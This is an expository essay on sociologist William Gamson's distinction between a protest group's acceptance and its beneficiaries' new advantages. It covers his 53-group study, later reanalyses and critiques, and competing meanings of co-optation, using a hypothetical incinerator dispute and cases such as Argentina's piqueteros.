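# Acceptance without gains: telling a challenger's seat at the table from a change in policy

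## What is the difference between being accepted and gaining something?

Sociologists distinguish between two results of protest. The government or company that a group opposes may start to deal with it, by asking its opinion, bargaining with it or giving it a place on a committee. The people the group protests for may also gain something, such as higher wages or cleaner air. Either result can come without the other. The sociologist William Gamson drew this distinction in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He used the term co-optation for cases where a group wins recognition but its people gain nothing.

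Suppose a city burns its rubbish in an incinerator that runs day and night. Some residents form a group to stop the burning at night, when the smoke settles over nearby streets. They march, collect signatures and fill the public gallery at council meetings. After a year, the council offers the group a place on its air-quality advisory committee, and the group's chair takes it. She now sees the emissions figures before the newspapers do, and council officers return her calls, but the incinerator still runs all night.

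If a group ends the year with acceptance but no change in policy, some members will call that progress, and others will say they have nothing to show for the year. Gamson's scheme lets an observer record both the acceptance and the lack of gains without deciding which side is right.

### The parties to a challenge

Gamson called a group like this one a challenger. A challenger is not among the interests that decision-makers routinely consult, and it mobilizes people to change what a more powerful party does. Goldstone (2004) describes challengers as those "outside the polity", meaning groups without regular access to government. An association of waste firms that meets the council every month may want to influence the same decision about the incinerator, but it is not a challenger because it already has regular access.

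The antagonist is the party whose conduct the challenger wants to change, here the city council. Some later definitions are narrower on this point. In a review of research on the political effects of movements, Edwin Amenta and co-authors (2010) define political movements as seeking change "through the state". Gamson's sample, by contrast, included many trade unions, whose antagonist is usually an employer.

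A challenger's constituency is the people it tries to mobilize, and its beneficiary is the people who would gain if its demands were met. The residents' group might recruit parents and doctors all over the city, while the people who would breathe cleaner air live on a dozen streets downwind, and many of them never sign anything. The gap was far wider in the American campaign against slavery, where much of the constituency consisted of free people in the North and the beneficiaries were enslaved people, whom slaveholders kept from joining any society. An observer who wants to know whether a challenge brought benefits has to look at the beneficiary, not at whether the members are satisfied.

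### Acceptance and new advantages

*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994), a review of the research up to that time, quotes Gamson's definitions of both results. Acceptance means that the antagonist has come to treat the challenger as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The antagonist need not agree with anything the challenger wants. The council can believe that night burning harms nobody and still concede that people downwind have a legitimate interest in the question and that this group speaks for them.

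Gamson looked for four signs of acceptance. The lightest is consultation, in which the antagonist asks for the challenger's views, as when a legislative committee invites a group's leaders to testify. In negotiation, the antagonist bargains with the challenger as the representative of its people, and does so beyond a single crisis meeting. Monthly meetings between council officers and the residents to bargain over the furnace's hours would qualify. Formal recognition is an explicit statement, usually in writing, that the challenger speaks for a particular group of people. The standard example is an employer signing a document that recognizes a union as the bargaining agent for its workers. Inclusion gives the challenger's members positions inside the antagonist's organization. Abigail Fuller's textbook chapter, *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, describes movements on behalf of homeless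 people that have sought inclusion by asking for representation on the city committees that make policy.

Inclusion counts as acceptance only while the person who holds the position still belongs to the group. If the residents' chair left the group to work for the council as an air-quality officer, the group would be no more accepted than before.

People may call any of these "a seat at the table", and "seat" is a convenient word for every recognized role in a decision, from being consulted to holding a vote or an office. Seats carry very different amounts of power. A witness at a hearing may get ten minutes, while a voting member of a licensing board may be able to block a permit. But an antagonist can grant any of the four without, at that moment, changing the conduct that the challenger objects to, so a challenger can be accepted without gaining the change it wants.

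Gamson's other result is new advantages. In the definition that Giugni quotes, the group's beneficiary "gains new advantages during the challenge and its aftermath". Summaries sometimes loosen the word "beneficiary". Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, describes new advantages as new gains for the movement or for the group on whose behalf it mobilizes. If gains for the movement count, then the chair's early sight of the emissions figures and a council grant towards the group's office rent are both new advantages. Almost every accepted group could then point to some new advantage, and the distinction would lose most of its use. Gamson's wording avoids this because it counts only gains for the beneficiary, here the people downwind, and neither the figures nor the grant changes the air they breathe.

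Asking who benefits also helps in a harder case, where the challenger is demanding a say in decisions. Fuller cites the women's suffrage movement as a challenger that sought inclusion in decision-making. On Gamson's definitions, the vote is a new advantage and not acceptance, though it resembles both. Acceptance belongs to the organization, whereas the vote goes to all women, including those who never joined a suffrage society or who opposed one. Congress could in principle have refused to receive any suffrage leader and still passed the amendment.

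New advantages count regardless of their cause. Suppose the marches have no effect, and the council stops the night burning only because fuel has become too expensive. The cleaner air still counts as a new advantage for the people downwind because it came during the challenge. This makes the scheme easier to apply, since an observer can record what the beneficiary received without proving why. But a record of new advantages is not, by itself, evidence that protest worked.

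### Four outcomes

Crossing the two results gives four possible outcomes.

| | The antagonist accepts the challenger | The antagonist does not accept the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| The beneficiary gains new advantages | Full response | Preemption |
| The beneficiary gains no new advantages | Co-optation | Collapse |

In a full response, the council gives the residents' group its seat on the committee and shuts down the furnaces at night. The people downwind get what the group wanted for them, and the group has a recognized voice in the next decision.

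In preemption, a group gains something without being accepted. The council refuses to meet the group, its leader calls the members cranks on local radio, and three months later the council announces that the furnaces will close from ten in the evening until six. The air improves, but when the council later considers building a second incinerator, the group has to start again as an outsider. The Townsend Movement, which began in 1934, comes close to this outcome. It campaigned for a pension of $200 a month for Americans aged sixty or older, funded by a sales tax. Fuller recounts that Congress never enacted the plan, but that the movement influenced the Social Security Act of 1935 and older people made substantial gains. Whether the case fully counts as preemption depends on how officials treated the movement's leaders in the meantime.

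Co-optation is the case as it first stood, with the chair on the committee and the furnaces burning all night.

In a collapse, the council neither deals with the residents' group nor changes the hours. The absence of both results puts a case in this cell. The group may well fall apart, as the word "collapse" suggests, but it doesn't have to.

The table does not rank preemption against co-optation. A resident with asthma would presumably choose preemption. Someone who expects twenty more years of decisions about waste might prefer the committee place, expecting it to bring gains later. Gamson treated each dimension as a kind of success, and Goldstone points out that this makes moving inside the polity a success even for a group that achieves none of its policy goals. In everyday usage, by contrast, calling a group co-opted means accusing it of having failed or sold out.

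The four labels have also lasted longer than one would expect from their role in the original research. Giugni remarks that Gamson hardly used the typology in the statistical part of the book, which mostly examines acceptance and new advantages separately.

### The claim that Gamson was testing

Gamson wanted two measures because his book argued against pluralism, a school of political science whose most prominent member was Robert Dahl. Pluralists held that no single elite controlled American politics, and that people with a shared grievance could organize, compete with the many other groups and get part of what they wanted. David Truman, another pluralist, thought that such groups formed more or less spontaneously when a disturbance in society threatened people's interests. On this account people had little reason to riot or march, and Gamson complained that pluralists left those who did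 to the social psychologist, whose training prepared him to "better understand the irrational". Gamson saw protest as "simply politics by other means". The sociologist J. Craig Jenkins and co-authors later cited this phrase as the assumption behind research on political opportunity, which studies how openings in the political system encourage excluded groups to mobilize.

Giugni calls the book basically a critique of the pluralist view, and its chapter titles support that description. The first is "The permeability of the political arena" and a later one is "The limits of pluralism". Permeability means how easily outsiders can get in, and measuring it requires deciding what counts as getting in.

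An observer who counted only recognition would record the residents' group as an outsider whom the system had let in. A government that gave every protest group a committee place, but changed none of its policies, would get a perfect score for openness. Counting only benefits leads to the opposite mistake. A government that refused to speak to any protest group, but made concessions whenever street protests became too disruptive, would also look open, although no outsider had gained a say in its decisions. Such concessions may not last. Giugni reports the argument of Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, two scholars of poor people's movements, that authorities make concessions to quiet a protest and withdraw them once it has subsided.

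The pluralist picture includes both a hearing and a share of the results, so full response fits it best. Many challengers in any of the other three cells would be awkward for pluralists. Many co-opted challengers, in particular, would suggest that groups can enter the system easily but have difficulty changing its policies.

Pluralists can fairly reply that somebody has to lose in open politics too. If the chair makes her case on the committee, and the council listens and then decides to spend the money on schools, the residents have lost an argument but haven't been shut out. A single co-opted outcome is therefore very weak evidence about whether a political system is open, and even a run of them needs to be compared with how often established groups lose. Gamson addressed part of this problem by studying a sample of challengers instead of a few famous ones. By Fuller's account, about half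 of the sample won most or all of the new advantages they sought.

*Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly, 1981), a paper on how other scholars had used Gamson's book and two works by the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, repeats Gamson's admission that comparing cases on that scale had "ripped each from its historical context". In his part of the paper, Gamson minded the critics less than the readers who had borrowed his arguments without their qualifications. Some had taken from the book the lesson that violence works, a conclusion he had explicitly declined to draw in that simple form.

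### Two meanings of co-optation

Co-optation is easy to oversimplify because the word has two meanings. In Gamson's table it is an outcome in which a challenger gains acceptance but no new advantages. Elsewhere it usually means something that happens to a challenger during the challenge. Smith Stegen (2008), in *Consciousness or Co-optation*, a dissertation on ethnic politics in Ecuador and Australia, starts from the question of how political challengers can avoid "co-optation and other forms of moderation". Co-optation in that sense is one of several hazards that can make a group more moderate.

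Co-optation can mean an outcome or a process. In a co-opted outcome, a challenger is accepted but wins no new advantages, whatever anybody intended. The co-optation process is the series of steps by which an antagonist absorbs a challenger and weakens its opposition, regardless of what happens to the policy.

The co-opted outcome and the process of co-optation can each occur without the other. The council might offer the committee place in good faith, then discover that its contract with the incinerator's operator guarantees night burning for five more years. If the residents keep marching throughout, the outcome is co-opted even though no one has absorbed or weakened them. Or the council might set out to tame the group, and fill the chair's diary with meetings until the marches stop, only for a court to order the furnaces shut at night. The process is then complete, but the outcome is a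 full response. An observer can establish a co-opted outcome from the committee's membership list and the incinerator's operating hours. Establishing the process also requires finding out whether the group marched less after its chair joined the committee, whether it began to ask for less, and whether the council's offer was the reason.

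## How did Gamson code 53 groups, and do his results hold?

An observer can determine the outcome of the incinerator dispute from a committee membership list and an operating schedule. Gamson needed comparable evidence for groups dating as far back as the early nineteenth century. He explains in the paper by Williams and colleagues that he relied on secondary sources, meaning historians' published work, wherever he could, and used original documents only as a last resort.

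Relying on historians' accounts made a study of 53 groups feasible, but it limited the coding to what historians had thought worth recording. A historian is likely to mention a new law or a signed union contract, but has less reason to mention that a legislative committee briefly heard a group's leaders. The slightest forms of acceptance may therefore be missing from the record more often than the benefits are, which would make some co-opted groups look like collapses.

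### The sample and the coding

*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a survey of research on nonviolent action, describes Gamson's sample as a random selection from hundreds of American organizations. Famous movements tend to be those that won, or lost dramatically, whereas a random sample also includes groups that hardly anyone remembers. It can include only groups on the original list, though, and a short-lived group that left no papers was unlikely to be on it.

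Each case was an organization, not a whole movement, so several cases could belong to the same broad struggle. Giugni reports that critics objected to this choice of unit because trade unions made up a large proportion of the sample and because it is hard to decide on a group's identity over time. If a union merges with a rival and changes its name, a coder has to choose between one long challenge and two short ones, and the choice can change the outcome recorded.

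For every group, Gamson recorded what it demanded, how it was organized, what tactics it used and what its opponents did to it, as well as whether it won acceptance and new advantages. He would code the residents' group from the incinerator dispute as having a single issue, night burning. It does not want to displace its antagonist, only to have the council change a schedule. It offers members nothing that non-members lack, it has used no violence and suffered none, and it has not split. Whether its chair and signature sheets amount to a bureaucracy depends on how much of its work follows written rules.

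The coder also has to decide when to stop counting gains. Gamson's definition includes gains made during a challenge and in its aftermath, and the length of the aftermath matters a great deal for co-optation. Suppose the council shuts the furnaces at night three years after the chair joins the committee. A coder who is still counting gains will record a full response, while one who stopped after two years will leave the group coded as co-opted. A short window will therefore produce more co-opted groups than a long one from the same history.

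Giugni (1998) notes in *Was It Worth the Effort?* that Gamson printed the complete coded data as an appendix. Other sociologists could therefore rerun the analysis without repeating the historical work. Several did, and the book's second edition (1990) included their reanalyses.

### How many groups won

Fuller reports that 49 percent of the groups won new advantages, or 26 of the 53. The other 27 include all the groups that were co-opted and all those that collapsed, but neither Fuller nor Giugni reports how many there were of each.

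For the 49 percent figure, Fuller counts as successful only groups that won "most or all" of what they sought, so a group that won a small part of its program counts as unsuccessful, along with groups that won nothing. A group in the co-opted cell might therefore have won something for its beneficiary, but not much of what it had asked for.

A sample of 53 also gives an imprecise estimate. If it was a simple random sample, the 95 percent margin of error on a share of 49 percent is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true success rate among the groups on the list could be anywhere from roughly 36 to 62 percent. This is enough to reject the idea that challengers almost never or almost always win, but it is a poor basis for finer claims. A share based on only a handful of the 53 groups would be even less reliable.

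### Which groups did better

Gamson started from several questions, including which strategies work under which circumstances. In Giugni's reading, the book mainly addresses a different one: "What organizational characteristics influence the success of the challenge?" Most of the results concern features that a group can control.

Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. An antagonist can presumably grant one request more easily than five, but part of the difference may come from how success is measured. A group that wins its only demand has achieved everything it sought, while a group that wins two of its five demands has achieved less than half, even though its beneficiary may be better off than the first group's.

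Groups that wanted to displace their antagonist did badly. Fuller illustrates this with American labor organizations. Those that asked employers for concessions had some success, while early groups that wanted workers to take over and run companies had none. Revolutionary groups that sought to replace the government also failed.

Successful groups were also more likely to use selective incentives, which are benefits that go only to people who take part. Without them, a resident downwind of the incinerator may leave the work to her neighbors, because she will breathe the cleaner air whether or not she attends a meeting. A union that pays sickness benefits only to its members gives people a reason to join that does not depend on whether the union wins.

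Gamson found that successful groups tended to be bureaucratic, with written rules and fixed roles, and centralized, with one leader or committee making the main decisions. They also tended to avoid factionalism, or open splits among members. Piven and Cloward took nearly the opposite view. In Giugni's summary, they argue that movements have a chance of success to the extent that they avoid building a strong organization.

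The result about unruly tactics drew the most attention. Groups that used violence or other disruptive methods were more likely to succeed, and groups that were attacked were less likely to. This result rests on few cases. In the paper by Williams and colleagues, Gamson reports that fewer than 30 percent of the groups, so at most 15, had any violent interactions. In some cases, authorities or hostile third parties attacked a group that could not or did not fight back, and all of those groups failed. In the others, the group took an active part in the fighting, whoever had started it, and these groups succeeded slightly more often than average. Violence was a central strategy for no more than one or two of them.

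Gamson thought the pattern suggested that groups turn to violence out of impatience, when they are already confident and gaining influence, more than out of desperation. If he was right, confidence may explain both the violence and the success, and a weaker group that copied the tactics should not expect the same result. Robert Alford and Roger Friedland's 1975 review of research on political participation gave the simpler reading that Gamson complained about. According to an abstract in Williams's bibliography, the review cited the book to support the view that groups using violence achieve the most notable successes.

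Research on strikes gives another reason for caution, because Gamson's sample contained so many unions. David Snyder and William Kelly studied strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 and found that violent ones succeeded less often than peaceful ones. Philip Taft and Philip Ross examined violent labor conflicts in the United States and concluded that violence almost always harmed unions. Edward Shorter and Charles Tilly found the reverse in France. Giugni, who reviews all three studies, sees no consensus.

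Different circumstances might explain some of the disagreement. Fuller describes Daniel Cress and David Snow's study of homeless people's organizations in American cities. Some successful organizations combined disruption with allies on the city council, while others avoided disruption and worked in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Where an organization had both the allies and the agency, its tactics made no difference. A table comparing disruptive groups with peaceful ones would hide this pattern by averaging over these situations.

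Gamson gave less attention to the historical setting in his book. He found that it made little difference whether a group was active in quiet or turbulent times, but that political crises did seem to affect outcomes.

### The reanalyses

Gamson mainly used tables that compared one trait with one outcome. Such a table might show that bureaucratic groups succeeded more often, but if those groups also tended to have a single demand, it cannot show which of the two traits was connected with success. Separating them would require comparing groups that are alike in other respects, and the sample is too small for that. Three yes-or-no traits create eight combinations with an average of fewer than seven groups in each, and five traits create 32 with an average of fewer than two.

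Multivariate methods get around this by assuming a simple form for the relationships, usually that each trait adds a fixed amount to the chance or degree of success. They then estimate all the amounts together. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, applied several such methods to the 53 groups. Factor analysis reduced overlapping measurements to a few underlying ones, and multidimensional scaling arranged cases by their similarity. Multiple regression estimated each trait's contribution with the others held constant. Discriminant analysis looked for the weighted mix of traits that best separated the classes of outcome.

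According to Giugni, Steedly and Foley found that the strongest predictor of success was having no wish to displace the antagonist. The number of alliances came next, followed by the absence of factionalism, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to use sanctions. Gamson had not emphasized alliances, but Steedly and Foley found that groups with many strong alliances tended to do better than groups that fought alone.

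Steedly and Foley gave much less weight to violence, writing that it "does not greatly aid the prediction of group outcome" because established groups react to it unpredictably. Yet Giugni's 1998 review counts their paper among those that back Gamson on the effectiveness of violence. Both descriptions can be right if sanctions include strikes and boycotts and made a positive but small contribution. Even so, the paper is weak support for a claim that violence helps.

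Steedly and Foley reported that their models explained most of the variance in degree of success, but a model with many predictors will fit a small sample fairly well by chance. In an ordinary regression on 53 cases, 20 predictors with no real connection to success would on average account for 20/52 of the variance, or about 38 percent. It is better to test a predictive equation on groups that were not used to produce it.

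In a 1981 reanalysis, John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross asked whether control over a protest group's success lay with the group itself (its beliefs, goals and organization), with third parties that supported or restrained it, or in the situation where the conflict took place. They used factor analysis together with path analysis, a chain of regressions that separates a factor's direct effect from its indirect effect through other factors. For instance, an ally might help a group directly by lobbying the council, or indirectly by making the police less willing to break up its marches. They concluded that factors under the protesters' control mattered more than third parties or the situation, and that beliefs and goals mattered most, with organization also important.

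These two reanalyses broadly agree with Gamson, but they add limited independent support because they use the same 53 groups and mostly the same coding. If Gamson's sources exaggerated the unity of successful groups, as a union's admiring historian might, the error would affect every later analysis of the data. Better techniques can show that a pattern in the data doesn't depend on crude tables, but they can't show that it would appear in another sample.

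To collect new evidence, the Conflict Research Group of the European Consortium for Political Research planned a study of 180 protest groups in six countries between 1960 and 1980. According to Giugni, the team meant to innovate by comparing countries, following how each conflict developed over time, and examining the causes, correlates and consequences of the tactics that groups chose.

### Goldstone's challenge

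In 1980, the sociologist Jack Goldstone made the most serious attack on the results. He criticized how Gamson had classified cases and outcomes, reanalyzed the data, and found that neither organization nor tactics affected whether a group succeeded.

Goldstone also examined when groups succeeded, using a stochastic model, which treats success as an event that has some chance of happening in each period. If bureaucratic organization raised that chance, bureaucratic groups would tend to succeed sooner. In a simplified example, if bureaucratic groups had a 10 percent chance of winning each year and other groups had a 5 percent chance, about 65 percent of the bureaucratic groups would have won after ten years, compared with about 40 percent of the others. He found that the timing of success was independent of organization and tactics.

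Goldstone argued instead that challengers win when a national crisis, such as a depression or a major war, shakes the whole political system, and that their own preparations do little to make them win sooner. He proposed that a model built around such crises should replace resource mobilization, the approach that explains the fortunes of protest groups largely by their organization and resources. Gamson's book was a leading example of that approach.

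Gamson replied in the same year, and Steedly and Foley joined the exchange. A year later, in the paper by Williams and colleagues, Gamson described his part in the dispute in the third person and with some irony. He wrote that Goldstone was concerned with the "unscientific" character of the book and its failure to use certain techniques. This, he wrote, had allowed Gamson "to play the broader scholar" and show how a technician had lost sight of the theoretical argument and the historical cases. He admitted that Goldstone's criticism was easier to answer than one historians could have made, that he knew too little about each case, but they had mostly ignored the book.

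A statistical model should reasonably be expected to make sense of the cases, but that requirement does not by itself answer the finding about timing. If well-organized groups had a better chance each year, we would expect them to have won sooner on average, whatever the historical detail.

A stronger defense of organization is that it may help a group last. A crisis might arrive in the fifteenth year of a dispute, for example, and every surviving group might win something. If 80 percent of the well-organized groups had survived until then, but only 50 percent of the others, organization would have made a large difference to who won. Comparing the winners' dates of success would not reveal this, because they would all have won at the same time. Gamson could therefore be right about organization even if Goldstone is right about timing.

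Goldstone denied that organization affected success, which would rule this out, but a sample of 53 is too small to establish a negative result so firmly. If about half of the groups were bureaucratic, the success rates of the two halves would have to differ by roughly 27 percentage points for a conventional test to distinguish the difference from chance. A trait that raised a group's chances from 40 to 55 percent would matter a great deal to its members, and Goldstone could easily have missed it. The small sample also weakens Gamson's positive findings, because effects that pass the test in samples this small tend to be overestimates.

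In 1992, R. Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof examined how far the conclusions depended on whose coding one accepted. They ran multivariate analyses on Gamson's original data, on a version with Goldstone's suggested changes, and on a version with their own changes. They measured success by new advantages alone, and their results suggested that it was important to avoid displacement goals and factionalism. Giugni counts this as support for Gamson's emphasis on what groups do and how they organize. But Frey, Dietz and Kalof accepted enough of Goldstone's argument to call for a model that "incorporates both strategy and structural constraints".

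Displacement is the best-supported correlate, since it also came first on Steedly and Foley's list. Factionalism comes next, and the case for bureaucracy, centralization and violence is much weaker. Even factionalism may not cause failure, because members of a losing group have more to quarrel about.

### Whether the cases are independent

The sociologist Morris Zelditch raised a more basic objection in a 1978 review essay. He pointed out that one group's success may depend on what happened to others in the sample, whereas nearly all the calculations above assume that the 53 cases are independent.

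Trade unions illustrate the difficulty. Once one union forces a large employer to sign a contract, other employers may settle with their workers to avoid a similar strike. A new law on collective bargaining could bring recognition to several unions at once. In either case, a coder would record several successes that all stemmed from one event. Goldstone's national crises would have the same effect on a larger scale, since one crisis could decide many challenges together.

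Because of this dependence, the 53 groups carry less information than 53 independent groups would. Suppose, for illustration, that the groups came in clusters of about five and that outcomes within a cluster had a correlation of 0.3. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2, so the 53 groups would carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. Including more traits of each group in the regressions described above does not by itself solve this problem.

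Zelditch also criticized Gamson for failing to separate mobilization by challengers from mobilization by groups that already belonged to the polity. An organization with regular access to officials cannot gain acceptance by protesting, because officials already accept it. If a coder treats such an organization as a challenger, any campaign it loses will look like co-optation. Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, later argued that this mixture is common, and that protest is more often one of several methods used by people already active in politics. If so, sorting outsiders from insiders is harder than giving each group a single label.

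### What remains of the co-opted cell

Most of this research was about success, which is ambiguous when a group wins recognition but its beneficiary wins nothing. The scores below compare the four outcomes under three possible measures, with one point for each kind of gain.

| | Acceptance only | New advantages only | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Preemption | 0 | 1 | 1 |
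| Co-optation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Collapse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analysis of acceptance alone cannot distinguish a co-opted group from one that won both acceptance and new advantages. Frey and his co-authors analyzed new advantages, so in their data a co-opted group had the same score as a collapsed one. Adding the two measures gives co-optation and preemption the same middle score, although they are opposites.

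To find that out, one would have to compare accepted groups whose beneficiaries gained with accepted groups whose beneficiaries did not. The best-supported correlates may not help much. A group that wants to abolish its antagonist is unlikely to get a seat from it, so displacement goals probably explain collapse better than they explain co-optation. Factionalism is a better candidate, because an antagonist can accept a divided group and then exploit its divisions, but a link between factionalism and failure in general does not show that this happened.

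Bureaucracy and centralization may also affect the two kinds of success differently. An employer who wants to sign an agreement needs an organization with officers who can sign it, so bureaucracy might help mainly with acceptance. Central leadership might help more with winning new advantages, by letting a group act quickly and hold together under pressure. If so, a bureaucratic group with weak central leadership would be especially likely to win acceptance without new advantages. But Giugni's summaries connect both traits with success in general, and that correlation is not evidence that they affect the two kinds differently.

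Even the right comparison would be difficult with so few groups. If a third of the 27 unsuccessful groups had won acceptance, which is a generous assumption, nine would count as co-opted. If a historian then found an overlooked concession to one of them, that category would shrink by 11 percent. If six of the nine were bureaucratic, recoding two of those six as non-bureaucratic would lower the share from 67 to 44 percent. Gamson's data can establish that acceptance and new advantages did not always occur together, but they give little basis for predicting which accepted groups will win anything for their beneficiaries.

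## Is acceptance without gains the same thing as co-optation?

Gamson uses "co-optation" for cases where a group has a seat at the table but its people have gained nothing. Observers often suspect that the antagonist has tamed such a group, and the term encourages that suspicion, although his scheme does not require any taming. Other scholars define co-optation by the taming itself, and some of them apply the word to groups that won a good deal.

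### Selznick's two kinds

The sociologist Philip Selznick brought the word "co-optation" into wide use with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The TVA was a US New Deal agency that controlled river land, fertilizer and hydroelectric power across a region. Its official policy was to make decisions with local people, hence "grass roots". Betz (1964) quotes Selznick's definition in *Philip Selznick*, a master's thesis on his theory of organizations. An organization co-opts when it absorbs new elements into its leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

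The definition contains an act and a motive but leaves open what the absorbed people get. Selznick thought this depended on why the organization needed them. An organization that wants its authority to look legitimate, or wants an orderly way to reach the public, will use formal co-optation. The organization gives outsiders a public role and some administrative work, but "without an actual transfer of power" (Selznick, quoted in Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018, *Dusty Books?*). If it instead faces pressure from a particular center of power, it will use informal co-optation and let the powerful party influence its decisions. Selznick expected organizations to keep this sharing of power quiet, because openly yielding to private interests looks improper.

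In the incinerator dispute, formal co-optation might start with the chair's place on the air-quality committee. The council asks her to explain the burning schedule at neighborhood meetings and to collect complaints about the smell. She now does some of the council's work and takes some of the blame for its decisions, but she has no say over the burning hours. The council's relationship with the firm that operates the furnaces is informal co-optation, because the firm has no seat but council officers telephone its manager before they change anything.

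Informal co-optation changed policy at the TVA. According to Betz, the agency brought agricultural interests into its decision-making because they were a critical center of power in the valley states. Hinings and colleagues say this deflected the agency from its original goals, and Selznick did not think the change was for the better. The case differs from the everyday picture of co-optation, in which a strong organization absorbs a weak group and carries on as before.

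This does not fit Gamson's co-opted cell. If outsiders get the policy they want and the antagonist deals with them, the outcome is a full response. The same history looks like preemption to a coder who has only the public record and finds no sign of the private dealings in it. Many of Selznick's informal cases would not enter Gamson's table at all, because a party that is already a center of power is not a challenger.

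Selznick's distinction between formal and informal co-optation is still useful for challengers, because both can operate at the same time. The residents' seat and the operator's telephone calls are part of the same decision, and the calls may explain why the residents have gained nothing from the seat. An observer who studies only the relationship between the council and the residents would miss this and might blame the chair for being too polite.

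### What authorities can give instead of a policy

A group can also be recognized without winning any gains even when no one has absorbed it. *Protest as a Political Resource*, a late-1960s paper by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, starts with people who have almost nothing to bargain with. Fifteen people who sit down in a mayor's office cannot compel the city to do anything, but they can hope that newspapers and television will carry the protest to people whose opinion the mayor cares about. Lipsky called these people the protest target's reference publics, and he thought protest by the powerless succeeded when these publics sided with the protesters.

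Since the pressure comes from the onlookers, the target can relieve it by satisfying them. Lipsky described six ways of doing this, based mostly on his observation of city agencies, though he expected them to apply to other targets.

- The agency can offer symbolic satisfactions, such as a ribbon-cutting, a walking tour with reporters or an expensive study.
- It can offer token material satisfactions by fixing the cases that reached the newspapers and leaving the general problem alone.
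- It can reorganize internally so that it handles crises faster, which takes the edge off the next protest.
- Officials can plead that they lack the money or the authority to do more.
- They can discredit the protest's leaders, for example by suggesting that nobody stands behind them.
- They can postpone a decision, most often by sending the subject away for study.

Lipsky added that an agency may do any of these things sincerely. New York housing officials acquired the power to enter the worst buildings, make repairs and exterminate rats, which mattered a great deal to the tenants. But the city could not treat every building as an emergency without far more money, and moving staff to the publicized cases meant neglecting routine ones.

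A seat can easily serve as a symbolic satisfaction, although it is not on Lipsky's list. A photograph of the residents' chair beside the head of the air-quality committee may reassure people across the city who disliked the smoke in principle but never had to breathe it. Once those people stop writing to the council, the residents have lost the allies who made the council listen. This can happen even if the chair is as determined as ever and her group has kept all its members.

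Lipsky aimed part of this argument at Robert Dahl, the pluralist Gamson also had in mind. Dahl had written that officials may satisfy an active group with substantive policies, appointments, respect or even a display of the right emotions. Lipsky objected to listing such different rewards together, and he doubted that officials always set out to satisfy the active group itself. Gamson's table addresses the first objection by recording recognition and benefits separately. It does not record the reference publics, so a coder can see that the residents won a seat and no cleaner air, but not whom the seat was meant to please.

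Token satisfactions create another problem for the table. If the council shuts the furnaces only on the two nights of the city's summer festival, which cell the group belongs in depends on how large a gain the coder requires.

### Absorption by stages

Coy and Hedeen (2005), in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, treat co-optation as a process that builds over decades, unlike Lipsky's tactics, which are single moves. Their case is community mediation in the United States, in which a neutral person, often a volunteer, helps people in a dispute reach their own settlement. The movement began in the late 1970s as an alternative to courts, which its supporters considered costly, slow and unresponsive. They also wanted to train ordinary people, advance social justice and give communities control over how they resolved their conflicts.

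Over the next quarter century, community mediation became an established institution and developed close working ties with the court system it had set out to replace or avoid. Coy and Hedeen divide this history into four stages, each with several steps, and identify "degrees and dimensions" of co-optation. They focus much of their analysis on the decisions and dilemmas that mediation activists face while working with both their communities and the courts.

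Suppose a mediation center agrees to take small cases from a local court because the cases will keep its volunteers busy. A few years later most of its cases come from the court, so it adopts the court's forms and deadlines. The court then starts paying for each case closed, and the center drops the evening classes where it taught mediation to neighbors. Each decision is sensible given the last one, and nobody ever has to decide to tame the center. The steps matter because the founders would probably have refused the final arrangement if the court had offered it on the first day.

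The mediation movement also had several aims, and a court can adopt some of them without the others. If mediation through the courts turned out quicker and cheaper, people with disputes would have gained one thing the movement wanted for them, even as their neighborhoods lost control of the process. A coder using Gamson's table would have to choose one cell for this mixture. With Coy and Hedeen's degrees and dimensions, the coder could record that the movement lost ground on one aim while advancing on another.

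Coy and Hedeen derived their model from the history of community mediation, so its fit with that history is only weak evidence for it. They suggest only that scholars of other movements may find the model useful "in whole or in part". To test it, researchers would need to follow several movements from their first contact with an institution, including some that worked with it for years and were never absorbed.

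### Inclusion and control

In *Repertoires of Counter-Contention*, Weipert-Fenner and Wolff (2016) classify how political authorities respond to a movement that confronts them, and they leave gains out of the classification. The authorities may include or exclude the movement, and they may respect its autonomy or try to control it.

| | The authorities respect the movement's autonomy | The authorities try to control the movement |
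|---|---|---|
| They include it | Liberal-democratic inclusion | Co-optation |
| They exclude it | Marginalization | Repression |

Co-optation here means controlled inclusion, a term that Weipert-Fenner and Wolff take from the political scientist Philip Oxhorn. A movement could win every demand and still fall in the table's co-optation cell. The table records what the authorities attempt. Whether the movement actually loses its independence depends partly on what its leaders decide.

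Argentina's unemployed movement shows how far this scheme departs from Gamson's. Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, unemployed people blocked roads across the country to force officials to negotiate, and became known as the *piqueteros* after their pickets. By 2003, an estimated 200,000 to 360,000 of the country's roughly 2.3 million unemployed belonged to organizations of the unemployed. President Néstor Kirchner, who took office that year, met key demands, recognized the largest organizations as official negotiating partners and gave some of their leaders government posts. By Gamson's definitions, this is close to a textbook case of full response.

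Weipert-Fenner and Wolff call this co-optation. The organizations came to depend on state funds, and many of their most important organizers now worked for the government. Eventually, a large part of the movement hardly challenged the authorities. It broadened the president's base of support and brought its members significant benefits. Control remained informal and mostly free of coercion, so the organizations kept some independence.

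The *piqueteros* may have stopped blocking roads because they had got what they wanted, and a satisfied movement can look much like a controlled one. The best evidence of control in the Argentine case is that the government used the distribution of state funds, along with a public campaign against those who kept blocking roads, to weaken the groups that refused to cooperate. An organization that depended on such funds could see that it might lose them if it went back to blocking roads. Stronger evidence would be a later occasion when the cooperating groups had a serious grievance and kept quiet about it.

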